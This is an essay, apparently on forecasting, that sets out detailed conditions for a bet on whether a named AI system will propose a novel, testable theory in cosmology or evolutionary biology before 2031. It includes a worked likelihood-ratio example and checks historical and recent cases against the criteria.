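State of AI's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* predicts that agents will make "a meaningful scientific discovery end-to-end". Two people could watch the same events and disagree about "meaningful". Suppose that one physicist expects AI to propose a good theory by 2030, another doubts it, and they want to bet. They could ask whether, before 2031, an AI system they have named will propose a theory in cosmology or evolutionary biology that meets four conditions:

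1. **Content.** One mechanism explains at least two findings from a list of puzzles that the opponents agreed on in advance and kept from the system. It also gives a numerical prediction that differs from that of the best existing theory.
2. **Novelty.** Each opponent hires a specialist to look for earlier work. The theory fails if either finds a text that states both the mechanism and the prediction. Unpublished texts count if the system could have had access to them.
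3. **Human help.** People may supply data, published papers and the name of the field. They may not point out a puzzle, suggest a mechanism or choose among drafts. The developer keeps a complete log, and the system submits at most three theories.
4. **Testing.** The system files its prediction before scientists release the relevant data. By the end of 2033, new data must be at least 100 times as probable under its theory as under the best existing one.

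Five specialists settle disputes by majority vote. Each opponent picks two, and those four pick the fifth.

The testing condition requires a likelihood ratio of at least 100, meaning the result must be at least 100 times as likely under the new theory as under the existing one. Suppose the existing theory predicts a value of 0, the new one predicts 0.06, and the measurement has a standard error of 0.015. With normally distributed errors, a result of 0.06 gives a ratio of about 3,000 and passes, while 0.04 gives only about 14 and fails. If the existing theory is exactly right, a rival has at most a 1% chance of passing by luck. The number of submissions matters because three attempts raise that chance to at most 3%, while a thousand could produce as many as ten lucky passes on average.

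Claude's proofs fail the content condition because they are not about nature. Google's co-scientist fails the condition on human help because microbiologists gave it the puzzle. Hamilton's theory could pass the novelty search, despite Haldane's earlier remarks, because it made new predictions.

Guth's theory of inflation would have failed the testing condition, because COBE's data came too late. A standard that inflation fails is too strict for a "no" to count against machines. The two sides of the bet could address this by applying the same conditions on content, novelty and testing to theories that people publish in the same period, and cancelling the bet if none of those passes either. They would still have to agree on which human theorists to include.

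The sceptic should like the strict limit on human help, but the optimist may object that scientists don't work with AI this way. They could add a second question that lets a person choose the puzzle but is otherwise the same. If the optimist gave 30% to the first question and 60% to the second, while the sceptic gave 5% and 50%, they would know they disagree mainly about whether AI can find its own puzzles.
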